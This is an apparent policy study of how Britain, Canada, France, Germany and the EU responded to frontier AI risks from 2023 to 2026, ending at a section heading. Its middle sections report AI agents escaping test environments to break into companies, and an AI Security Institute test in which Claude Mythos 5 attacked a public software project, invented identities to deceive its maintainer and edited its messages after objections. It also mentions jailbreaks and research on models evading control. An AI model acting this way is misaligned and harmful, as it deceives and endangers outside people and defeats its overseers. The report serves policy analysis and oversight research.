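| March to May 2023: scientists and executives publish two warnings | Britain announces a summit in June and turns its AI taskforce towards safety | Weeks |
| From April 2025: models begin to complete expert-level hacking tasks | G7 leaders' statement on AI in June is mainly about growth | No visible rise in concern |
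| 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos | Canadian meeting, 10 April; Bank of England plans talks, by 13 April; G7 finance chiefs, 15 April; Australian regulator, 20 April | 3 days |
| April 2026: Britain publishes its tests of Mythos | British minister reports foreign interest and plans joint work with other middle powers, 28 April | Weeks |
| From 21 July 2026: companies disclose break-ins by AI agents | Thai cyber agency's notice, 31 July; joint declaration, 21 September | 10 days |
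| 8 September 2026: Coxon resigns; company heads call for a slowdown | Joint declaration, 21 September | 13 days |

Mythos, which had harmed nobody, drew a faster official reaction than the July break-ins, contrary to what we would expect if accidents were what moved governments. Central banks responded to Mythos within three days. The first official response to the break-ins listed in the table is a notice from Thailand's cyber response team, which said that more organisations were affected than OpenAI had first reported (ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026)).

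The most likely reason for the difference is that bank supervisors in Canada and Britain already had standing groups to discuss threats to the financial system, and a model that is good at hacking fitted their agenda. Few governments had an equivalent group for AI systems that leave a test environment without being told to, and the news came in late July, when many ministries and parliaments are half empty. The EU was better placed because its AI Act already dealt with loss of control and, according to the Commission, both companies had warned it early.

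The Canadian group met before the British test results came out, so British testing can't have started the April alarm, though it may have spread the alarm and changed its character. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, told reporters that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute after its work on Mythos (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). The institute belongs to her department, which gave her a reason to say so, but the interest she described is close to what Simmons and colleagues mean by learning.

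Imitation is harder to judge. The order of events in April is consistent with it, starting in Washington, then moving to Ottawa and London, and then to Canberra. But Gilardi's review *Transnational diffusion* defines diffusion as a consequence of interdependence between states, so governments that react separately to the same event are not copying one another. Canadian and British banks had their own reasons to worry about hackers. The Australian case looks more like emulation, since a regulator with nothing to add may still speak to avoid being the only one that stays silent. Thirteen days after the announcement, the country's markets regulator confirmed publicly that it was monitoring Mythos alongside its peers abroad (The Next Web's *ASIC joins global regulators monitoring Anthropic’s Mythos AI for banking system risks* (2026)).

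Competition over security explains governments' reactions in the spring well. An American company controlled who could use its model, and the European officials in Washington were asking for information they could not produce themselves. Claims Journal reports that the US government considered limiting foreign access to Anthropic's advanced models but decided against it, whereas Winter-Levy describes an order that the government later lifted. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published in June, described middle powers as anxious about their cybersecurity. Competition explains July less well, because the danger then came from models that had escaped their developers' control, not from a state or company that meant to use them.

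Argument had its best month in September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's warning spread so widely when other people had said much the same before him. The summer's incidents are an obvious part of the answer. When Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to issue a similar warning, he could not cite any case of AI agents breaking into outside companies, whereas Coxon could cite several. The incidents gave evidence to people who already wanted a policy, but did not make policy themselves. This is close to what Birkland proposed in 2018.

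### Why concern fell in 2025

Any explanation based on the events of 2026 also has to account for the year before. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the British institute's expert-level hacking tasks. A year later, Mythos completed nearly three-quarters of them. Yet official concern fell over much of that time, as the Paris summit and the G7 leaders' statement had shown.

Rishi Sunak's change of mind is the clearest example. He had convened the Bletchley summit, but in late 2025 he said that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate" and praised the companies for voluntarily letting British researchers test their models. The Bloomberg columnist who reported this in Mint saw the same shift in many governments, and attributed it to hopes of reviving weak economies and a feeling that strict rules could wait for clear evidence of widespread harm. Sunak had by then become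 an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, though he pledged the salary to charity.

Economic competition best explains why concern faded in 2025. The Trump administration loosened its approach, and governments that wanted investment were reluctant to look stricter. Competition did not ease in 2026, so it can't explain why concern came back, but it may explain why the responses were so mild. On 22 April, two weeks after the Mythos announcement, the Bank of England's group of major financial institutions declared the sector "prepared" (Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026)). The leaders who signed the September declaration asked for testing and oversight, but not for the slowdown that some company heads had just endorsed.

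Britain's own testers watched the scores climb during the year, yet its ministers showed no alarm in public, which fits poorly with the view that governments learn from tests. Mythos may have drawn a different reaction because it could complete a whole attack and not just isolated exercises. Or officials may have taken more notice of Anthropic's decision not to sell the model than of any score, since a finance minister can more easily interpret a company giving up money than a percentage on a hacking exercise.

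Not every incident has moved governments. In 2025 a criminal used Anthropic's coding agent to extort money, and governments kept talking about growth. Officials could treat that case as ordinary cybercrime because there was a human culprit to pursue, but they had no such person to blame for the Hugging Face incident.

Haas expected the experts in an epistemic community to have lasting influence through the institutions they help to create, and the British institute's record supports him. Sunak set it up in 2023, after the scientists' warnings and before any break-in of this kind. It survived 2025 under a new name, although governments had stopped listening to the experts' arguments. In April 2026 it had the staff, the practice networks and the agreement with Anthropic that it needed to test Mythos within weeks. In that sense, an argument from 2023 shaped the response to an event three years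 later.

### What the dates cannot prove

Some of the gaps in the table reflect meeting schedules more than how alarmed governments were. The spring meetings in Washington and the UN General Assembly in New York happen at fixed times each year. Anthropic happened to announce Mythos a week before the world's finance ministers were due in Washington. If it had announced Mythos in August, the G7 discussion might have come months later, and governments would have looked slower to respond even if they were just as concerned.

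The September joint declaration came within three months of the break-ins and 13 days after Coxon's resignation, so either could have prompted it. Twenty governments and the EU rarely agree on a text that quickly, which suggests that drafting began before he spoke and that the break-ins mattered more. His warning may still have persuaded some leaders to sign. The leaders' stated reasons don't settle the question, because politicians choose reasons that sound convincing, and a widely reported break-in is more convincing than a forecast.

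The effects of the events and the arguments are also hard to separate because both have a common cause, which is that models became much more capable. This made Mythos good at hacking, enabled agents to get out of their test environments, and frightened the people who worked with the models. A government that responded in September may have been reacting to the increase in capability, which it would have noticed in some other way if OpenAI had configured its tests better.

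The table also overrepresents government action, because journalists who cover an incident call regulators and print what they say, while a ministry that did nothing seldom announces it. Besides looking at dates, Haas and his contributors compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. Mythos allows a similar comparison, because governments everywhere learned of the model in the same week and only a few had people who could test it.

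## What has Britain built, and how did its politics change?

Britain's Conservative government under Rishi Sunak turned its AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Labour government elected in 2024 kept and renamed the institute. Neither government has given it legal power over the companies whose models it tests.

### Building the institute

Companies already tested their own models, so the government had to explain why the public should pay for more testing. The UK government argued in the institute's founding paper that the companies' tests followed no common standard. It also argued that only a government could test for dangers to national security, because this requires very sensitive knowledge. Critics replied that the institute might slow innovation or duplicate the companies' work, according to Eastern Eye.

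The institute had to recruit from the same small pool as the companies. In its first months it hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, along with 23 researchers. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff and had announced an office in San Francisco. By mid-2026, according to the AI Security Institute, it had more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the institute's American counterpart has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget.

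Its senior staff have come from intelligence and industry. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, once led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister. Ian Hogarth, who ran the taskforce, is the chair.

Companies let the institute examine their models under voluntary agreements. In late 2024 it worked with the American institute to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. It later signed research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The companies benefit because the institute's staff attack their safeguards and tell them which ones failed. In 2025 testers needed several hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation of models.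 They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from DSIT, the institute's parent department.

Other countries can use much of what the AI Security Institute has built. In April 2024 it published the code of Inspect, a framework that lets researchers give a model questions or practical tasks and score the results. It has since added dozens of ready-made tests, a library called ControlArena for experiments in controlling AI agents, and Inspect Scout, a tool for studying records of what agents did. A small institute abroad can therefore run many of the same tests without writing them itself, though it still needs access to the models. Britain also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems behave as people intend.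 By February 2026 it had raised £27 million and chosen 60 projects.

### A test that reached real people

One evaluation from July 2026 shows how the institute works and how testing can itself become dangerous. The testers wanted to compare an old cyber range with a new one. A cyber range is a closed computer network that imitates a real organisation's systems. They gave an AI agent a hacking task, such as finding a protected piece of data, and left it to work through many steps alone. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) reports that they ran the exercise 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July.

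The testers made two choices that mattered later. They switched off the models' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking, to measure the models' underlying ability. They also gave the agents live internet access to let them find their own tools, as real attackers would.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real targets outside the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project. This is a supply-chain attack, in which anyone who later builds on the project may install the code too. The agent invented several online identities to win over the project's maintainer. When someone objected publicly, it edited its earlier messages and considered starting again under a new name. It also tried to get strangers, or their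 AI coding tools, to run files it sent them.

A human reviewer rejected the code. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. The institute found no real-world harm, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic model implicated in new security breaches during tests*.

The case falls somewhere between the two kinds of incident that the companies disclosed that summer. The institute had given the agents an internet connection, so they did not break out as OpenAI's agents had before attacking Hugging Face. But nobody had told them to deceive a stranger. The results show a tendency that a score for hacking skill would have missed. They are weak evidence of how often these models would deceive people in ordinary use, because the testers had removed safeguards that customers can't switch off.

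The institute had exposed members of the public to agents that it had deliberately made less safe. It published an account within a week, and on 1 October it described its new security measures and the work that remained. It also built simulations to look for the same behaviour elsewhere, and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

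### From "safety" to "security"

The AI Security Institute took its present name on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, according to a note in the institute's *Our fourth progress report*. Ministers said at the time that it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

People who thought AI safety covered unfair systems as well as catastrophic ones had reason to object. The institute's study of biological weapons does not protect someone wrongly refused a job by a biased program. The government replied that other regulators already deal with discrimination, whereas few bodies anywhere can test frontier models. This is Britain's old policy of regulating AI according to how it is used, and it leaves people harmed by bias dependent on regulators with much less technical expertise.

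A second suspicion was that "security" meant dropping work on loss of control to please Washington. There is better evidence against this. When Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Parliament about the renamed institute, he said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain could not ignore this. The institute still researches whether models can copy themselves, manipulate people or evade control, and in 2026 it tested whether they would sabotage safety research. Its work also extends beyond security, to flattery by chatbots and the advice they give voters.

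### The law that Labour promised

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The party won that July. In the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, ministers said they would seek such a law but listed no bill. In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate the following year to make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and to give the institute more independence from ministers.

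No bill appeared, and by June 2025 ministers had postponed legislation in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, over which they were already fighting with musicians and writers. Press reports attributed some of the delay to a wish to stay in step with the Trump administration. Kyle's plan had been fairly modest, since it would mostly have required companies to do what they had already agreed to.

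Mythos did not immediately revive the bill. In *AI cyber threats*, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders on 15 April 2026 that AI models were becoming capable of hacking that once required rare expertise. They were writing to companies that might be attacked, not to those that made the models. A month earlier, a parliamentarian had asked how government departments were jointly preparing for loss of control of AI. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that many experts took the possibility seriously, and pointed to the institute's research.

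A narrower idea emerged in October 2026, incident reporting, in which developers or governments tell others about serious AI failures and near misses. At the end of November the government was still seeking this by agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists developers being "quick to report incidents" among the things Britain wants other countries to endorse. The same release promises a law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, that would require organisations to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The bill applies to essential services, data centres and companies that manage other firms' computers. A hospital attacked by an AI agent would therefore have a clear duty to report the attack, but the agent's developer might not.

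### Pressure from Parliament and the public

Campaigners had kept pressing ministers to fulfil their delayed promise. In August 2025, 60 parliamentarians signed a letter organised by the protest group PauseAI, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by publishing safety information on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model late. By December 2025 another group, ControlAI, had persuaded more than 100 members of both houses to support binding rules for the most powerful systems. That is a sizeable group, though Parliament has over 1,400 members and signing a campaign statement is easy for a politician.

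Attitudes in Westminster have changed considerably since 2018, when a House of Lords committee set aside superintelligent machines as a distraction. The House of Lords Library now briefs peers on how autonomous systems might escape human control, though it notes that nobody knows how likely this is.

In September 2026, warnings by Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger brought the argument to the House of Commons. Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI, and the former Cabinet Office minister Darren Jones called for a treaty on the development of superintelligence. Burnham, who took office in July, had already given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

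Some politicians wanted to go further. In an article for PoliticsHome, one parliamentarian announced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and seek a worldwide ban. The parliamentarian argued that nobody could control such a system once it existed, so it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support, and a British ban alone would have little direct effect because American and Chinese companies do most of the development. Supporters can answer that Britain would struggle to ask other countries for a ban it had not adopted itself.

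Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, also called for outside checks. In December 2026 she said that independent evaluators should see new AI models before release, according to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia jelentette veszély valós* (2026). She also wanted Britain to discuss the risks with China, even though she regarded Beijing as a security threat.

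### The letter of 30 November

On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors wrote to Burnham, who had the letter published the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) concerned recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which then builds the next.

In August 2026, Anthropic's models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet seen a model developed without people, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

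The directors thought trouble could come without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking. Errors those systems miss can then affect the next generation of models. Outsiders may also learn of this late, because companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release and may never release some. The directors warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

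The directors' conclusion was more cautious than many of the headlines. They wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They thought progress might speed up considerably as early as 2027, but said they did not know when or by how much. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow it, and so could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the directors' evidence came from the companies' own estimates.

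The institute's own measurements also show rapid progress, though they cover only hacking. In 2025 it found that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and later models improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Getting better at hacking does not necessarily make a model better at designing its successor, so these figures support the claim of rapid progress more than the claim about self-improvement.

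Burnham presented the letter on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who chair other committees and regularly question the prime minister. He quoted the directors' uncertainty and said the situation was not "all doom", but he also said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. That was a firmer claim than any in the directors' conclusion. He linked the danger to a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before. His office said the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, but the investigation was still under way.

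Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. Such committees settle disputes between departments, and this one could matter because the technology department wants investment in AI while the security services want caution. The recent Budget had set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, though Downing Street did not say how much would go to testing. Burnham also offered the institute's help to other countries and said he would seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

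Burnham's position was far from that of Sunak, who by late 2025 had come to oppose regulation. But Burnham did not announce the law that Labour had promised two years earlier. He asked the companies to be transparent, and the institute planned to draft voluntary standards for monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research and managing risks.

### Expertise without legal power

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release. OpenAI's cooperation doesn't answer the objection that a company can refuse. Three of four developers had reportedly not given the institute early access in 2024 either, despite their promise at Bletchley.

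Dependence on the companies could also affect what the institute is willing to publish. In August it embarrassed Anthropic by disclosing what Mythos 5 did to real people, and the report of the withheld model came a month later. The two may be unconnected, but officials who need a company's permission to do their jobs have a reason to avoid offending it. The August disclosure suggests they had not given in to that pressure. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), a magazine article published that October, described the institute as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

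People also move between the government and the companies. In September, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers how Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, while taking a senior job at Anthropic. She wanted to know what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two organisations. The institute has a similar problem, because it can hardly test frontier models without hiring people who have built them.

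There is a serious case for the voluntary approach. The institute says that working closely with companies helps it understand how they develop models and support their safety decisions. A law might secure access to finished models without making companies as candid about how they develop them. Other governments seem to find the British approach useful. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) called it a blueprint and reported that the Trump administration was considering somewhat similar rules for vetting models.

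However, those advantages don't require access to be voluntary. Bank supervisors have legal powers and still hold frank conversations with banks. Stuart Harvey, the head of the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Such a rule would have some force because companies want British customers, but a developer could decide that one medium-sized market was not worth the trouble.

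Even a legal right to test every model before release would leave a gap, because the danger the directors described could arise while a company was using a model privately to build the next one, months before it had anything to release.

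## How did Canada, France, Germany and the European Union take up the concern?

The European Union has legal power over AI developers, unlike Britain's AI Security Institute, but was slow to hire the kind of experts the institute employs. Canada, France and Germany each created an advisory institute after Britain did, and French and German regulators also work under the EU's law.

### Canada and Yoshua Bengio

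Canadian politicians had a particular reason to listen when Yoshua Bengio changed his mind about how soon human-level AI might arrive. He had expected it to be decades or even centuries away, but ChatGPT convinced him that it might be only years away, and he signed both of the public warnings issued in 2023. The federal government had long funded research like his, and its 2017 AI strategy supported three national institutes, including Mila, which Bengio founded in Montreal. Ministers could hardly treat him as an opponent of AI, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* still presents him as one of the inventors of modern AI.

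In February 2024 Bengio told a parliamentary committee that Canada needed an AI law quickly, even an imperfect one. The government already had a bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have placed duties on the makers of "high-impact" systems. The bill died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

Research won more support. In November 2024 the government opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, compared with £66 million a year for the British institute. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the institute's C$27 million research programme. It said in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) that Bengio's international report would be the first roadmap for the institute's research. However, Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to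 build community of researchers* that the programme's directors chose to begin with known and emerging risks and leave aside the danger of AI ending humanity.

The institute consists of a small policy office in the industry ministry and two streams of research. Scientists propose their own projects to CIFAR, while the National Research Council, a government laboratory, works on projects the government chooses. By late 2025 the council had begun 13 projects, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of autonomous agents, according to the ministerial briefing *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2025). The institute also has a testing and research agreement with Cohere, Canada's main developer of large models.

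CIFAR's grants are small. The first ten projects received C$100,000 each, and iNFOnews.ca's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* mentions one led by Bengio on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. Two larger projects deal with fake evidence in courts and with AI that handles some dialects badly. Awards in 2025 totalled C$2.4 million, according to Davidson (2026) in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*. In February 2026 CIFAR committed C$1 million to four Canadian projects within Britain's Alignment Project. Each project will receive up to C$165,000 a year, according to Brooks (2026) in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. Grants of this size can keep researchers in the field, but they can't support a testing laboratory like the British one.

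In June 2025 Bengio also launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit with about US$30 million from donors. AI companies are competing to build agents, which pursue goals by taking actions. LawZero is instead working on what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Such a system could check an agent's proposed actions by estimating the probability that each would cause harm, and software would block any action for which the probability was too high. Scientist AI would have to predict the consequences of an action about as well as the agent does, or it would miss some of the harm, and this will be hard to achieve because LawZero has far less computing power than the companies.

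### "AI for All" and Canada's agreements

Canadian prime minister Mark Carney launched a national AI strategy on 4 June 2026 (Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026)). Its main aim is to get more Canadians using AI, and the government wants 60% of businesses to use it by 2034, up from 12%. The government considers distrust an obstacle, since half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. The strategy therefore puts safety first among its six pillars and describes trust as "not a brake on innovation".

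The safety chapter offers C$50 million to expand the institute, equal to its founding budget, so that it can track new risks and test models openly. It also promises a certificate for trustworthy AI products and work on labelling AI-generated content. The government will "proactively work with" frontier AI companies to protect Canadians from cyber and national security threats. The chapter discusses deepfakes, privacy, biased algorithms and elections at greater length, and does not mention loss of control.

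The strategy promises laws on privacy and online safety. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that the strategy gave no dates for them, though the government introduced an online safety bill at about the time the firm was writing. Nothing in the chapter would replace the duties on developers that the failed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have created.

Canada is interested in allies partly because it has little influence alone. Later in June, AI policy advisers and advocates met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss Bengio's report. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, one adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, and argued that Canada first needed a coalition of middle powers. Another speaker had found that staff at American AI companies wanted middle powers to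 step in because the staff did not trust the US government to act in good faith.

Canada made two agreements that year, both more modest than a coalition. On 8 July, its institute and South Korea's agreed to exchange information on risks and testing tools and to work towards common standards for evaluating frontier AI. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026), the head of the Korean institute described it as a "sherpa" and not a regulator.

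In October Canada and Britain renewed their May 2024 partnership. They will work on shared security standards, hold regular exchanges about frontier models, and pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. According to the statement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, they will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. These could give Canada experience that it could not afford on its own budget. The statement places no obligations on developers, although Carney had already signed the September call for international oversight.

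### How frontier models entered European law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and lending, and left most others alone. A single model that could write a poem, screen job applicants or help with a cyberattack did not clearly fit any of these categories.

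EU governments began adding general-purpose AI to later drafts of the AI Act, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the companies that make such models. That November, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy objected and said they wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. France hoped to protect Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha.

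Negotiators reached a compromise on the AI Act in December 2023. It requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model and respect copyright law. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU market. Their developers must test them (including by attacking their safeguards), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Because the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger, the Commission can add a model trained with less, and a developer can argue that a model trained with more should be exempt.

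The Act gives few details on how a company should do all this. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies them. Independent experts drafted it, and Bengio chaired one of their working groups. The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must show in some other way that it obeys the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

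That chapter names four severe risks that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control

For each, the company must define levels of risk in advance and say which it would not accept. It then tests the model, usually with outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and may go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. It must explain that judgement in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm. It is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

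Much of this resembles what sixteen companies promised in Seoul, and the companies still choose their own thresholds, but an authority that can fine them now reads the results.

### France and its champion

France's opposition to binding rules in 2023 reflected a continuing conflict between strict rules on frontier models and President Emmanuel Macron's desire for a French company that can compete with the Americans. Such rules would apply to that company too. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Macron talked mainly about investment and opportunity.

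In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked nine AI companies on how they manage risk and put Mistral last, behind three Chinese companies. Mistral replied that the method penalised open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because the businesses that use them can build safeguards to suit their own needs. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* points out that the three Chinese companies also publish many open-weight models. Users who can add safeguards to a downloaded model can also remove them, which weakens Mistral's defence. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that Mistral had not answered its questionnaire, which may have lowered its score.

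The French state opened INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, on 31 January 2025, just before the Paris summit. It brings together four existing organisations: the national testing laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms (LNE, 2025). INESIA has no separate legal existence. The economy ministry's directorate for business and the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steer it, so people responsible for promoting French companies help run the body that studies those companies' products.

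INESIA took a year to publish a work plan. The plan lists eleven projects for 2026 and 2027, covering support for regulators, research on systemic risks, and the performance and reliability of AI. Outsiders now mostly have to rely on developers' own claims about the gravest dangers, such as biological weapons. INESIA wants to help check those claims by building test data and testing which safeguards work, and it also plans to study AI agents. According to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA*, the plan gives no dates for its most important results. In October 2026 Inria added a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems (LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026)).

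The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit started in Paris in 2024, took up catastrophic risk more directly. It teaches university courses, publishes a free textbook on AI safety and tests the filters meant to stop misuse of models. In September 2025 it helped launch an appeal by more than 200 prominent people for governments to agree on "red lines", things that AI must never do. CeSIA can say things that INESIA's steering offices might find awkward, but it has no power of its own and depends on persuading officials.

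Macron's tone had changed by the G7 summit he hosted in June 2026, days after Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models. He called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist". He urged wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together and their security agencies to cooperate. According to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*, he also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

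France was not among the first signatories of the September call, though Macron had asked for something similar in June. He then invited researchers, practitioners and business leaders to a 9 November meeting on AI safety at the Élysée Palace (Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026)). By late 2026 he was willing to call frontier AI dangerous, which he had rarely done in 2025, but he still wanted France to build it.

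### Germany after Mythos

The interior ministry and Karsten Wildberger's digital ministry lead Germany's work on AI safety. Chancellor Friedrich Merz takes part through the National Security Council, which he chairs. Much of the daily work falls to the BSI, which handles cybersecurity, and the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), a network regulator that now has a central role in enforcing the AI Act in Germany.

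Germany backed the idea of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit but did not create one in the two years that followed. By March 2025, the non-profit KIRA was lobbying for an institute, according to its entry in the parliamentary lobbying register (KIRA's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Mythos made the lack of an institute obvious. According to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse* (2026), the model found software flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades, and the German government at first had no access to it. Germans debated whether attackers could use it against the country's banks. The industry association Bitkom complained in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) that ministers lacked a detailed picture of what frontier models could do.

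Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June to create an institute. The US ban on foreign access came a few days later, too late to have caused the decision, but it strengthened the case for having German experts. The institute, named AISI Deutschland, began work in Berlin on 31 August with staff from the two agencies.

The BSI covers security, or protection against attacks and misuse. The Bundesnetzagentur covers safety, which dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) explains as concerning unintended errors, such as a self-driving car noticing an obstacle too late. An AI agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into a company fits both descriptions, and neither agency was set up to handle such a case. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals for the institute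 to study loss of control and weapons as well as cybersecurity, but the government has not settled the institute's exact scope.

Funding and pay are also undecided. Most proposals ask for €60 million to €75 million a year. Pralle and colleagues recommend a state-owned company, because ordinary public-sector salaries may not attract people who could work for Anthropic or OpenAI. Germany already runs an innovation agency this way, under a law that lets the agency pay above ordinary public-sector rates when necessary.

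The events of the summer changed how ministers spoke. In September Wildberger told the Süddeutsche Zeitung that people did not yet have the technical means to control agents that could free themselves from a protected environment or start cooperating on their own (*Digitalminister Wildberger fordert Regulierung für KI*). He said the risks had not been underestimated, but that nobody had listened. He wanted an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a duty to report AI incidents (dts, *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026)). He admitted that nothing would work without the United States and China.

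Merz's security council discussed AI on 14 September, and a week later he signed the joint call for binding safety rules, as taz's *Staatschefs fordern Regeln für menschliche Kontrolle* reported. Less than three years earlier, a different German government had tried to keep binding rules for AI models out of the AI Act.

In a speech in Berlin on 2 November, Merz warned that AI could cause "massive damage" through error or malice and concluded that Europe must avoid relying on others for the technology, according to ABC Color's *Merz defiende como una necesidad la soberanía europea* (2026). That conclusion only partly follows, because a German model could be just as hard to control as an American one, although German authorities would find it easier to inspect.

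### What the AI Office can enforce

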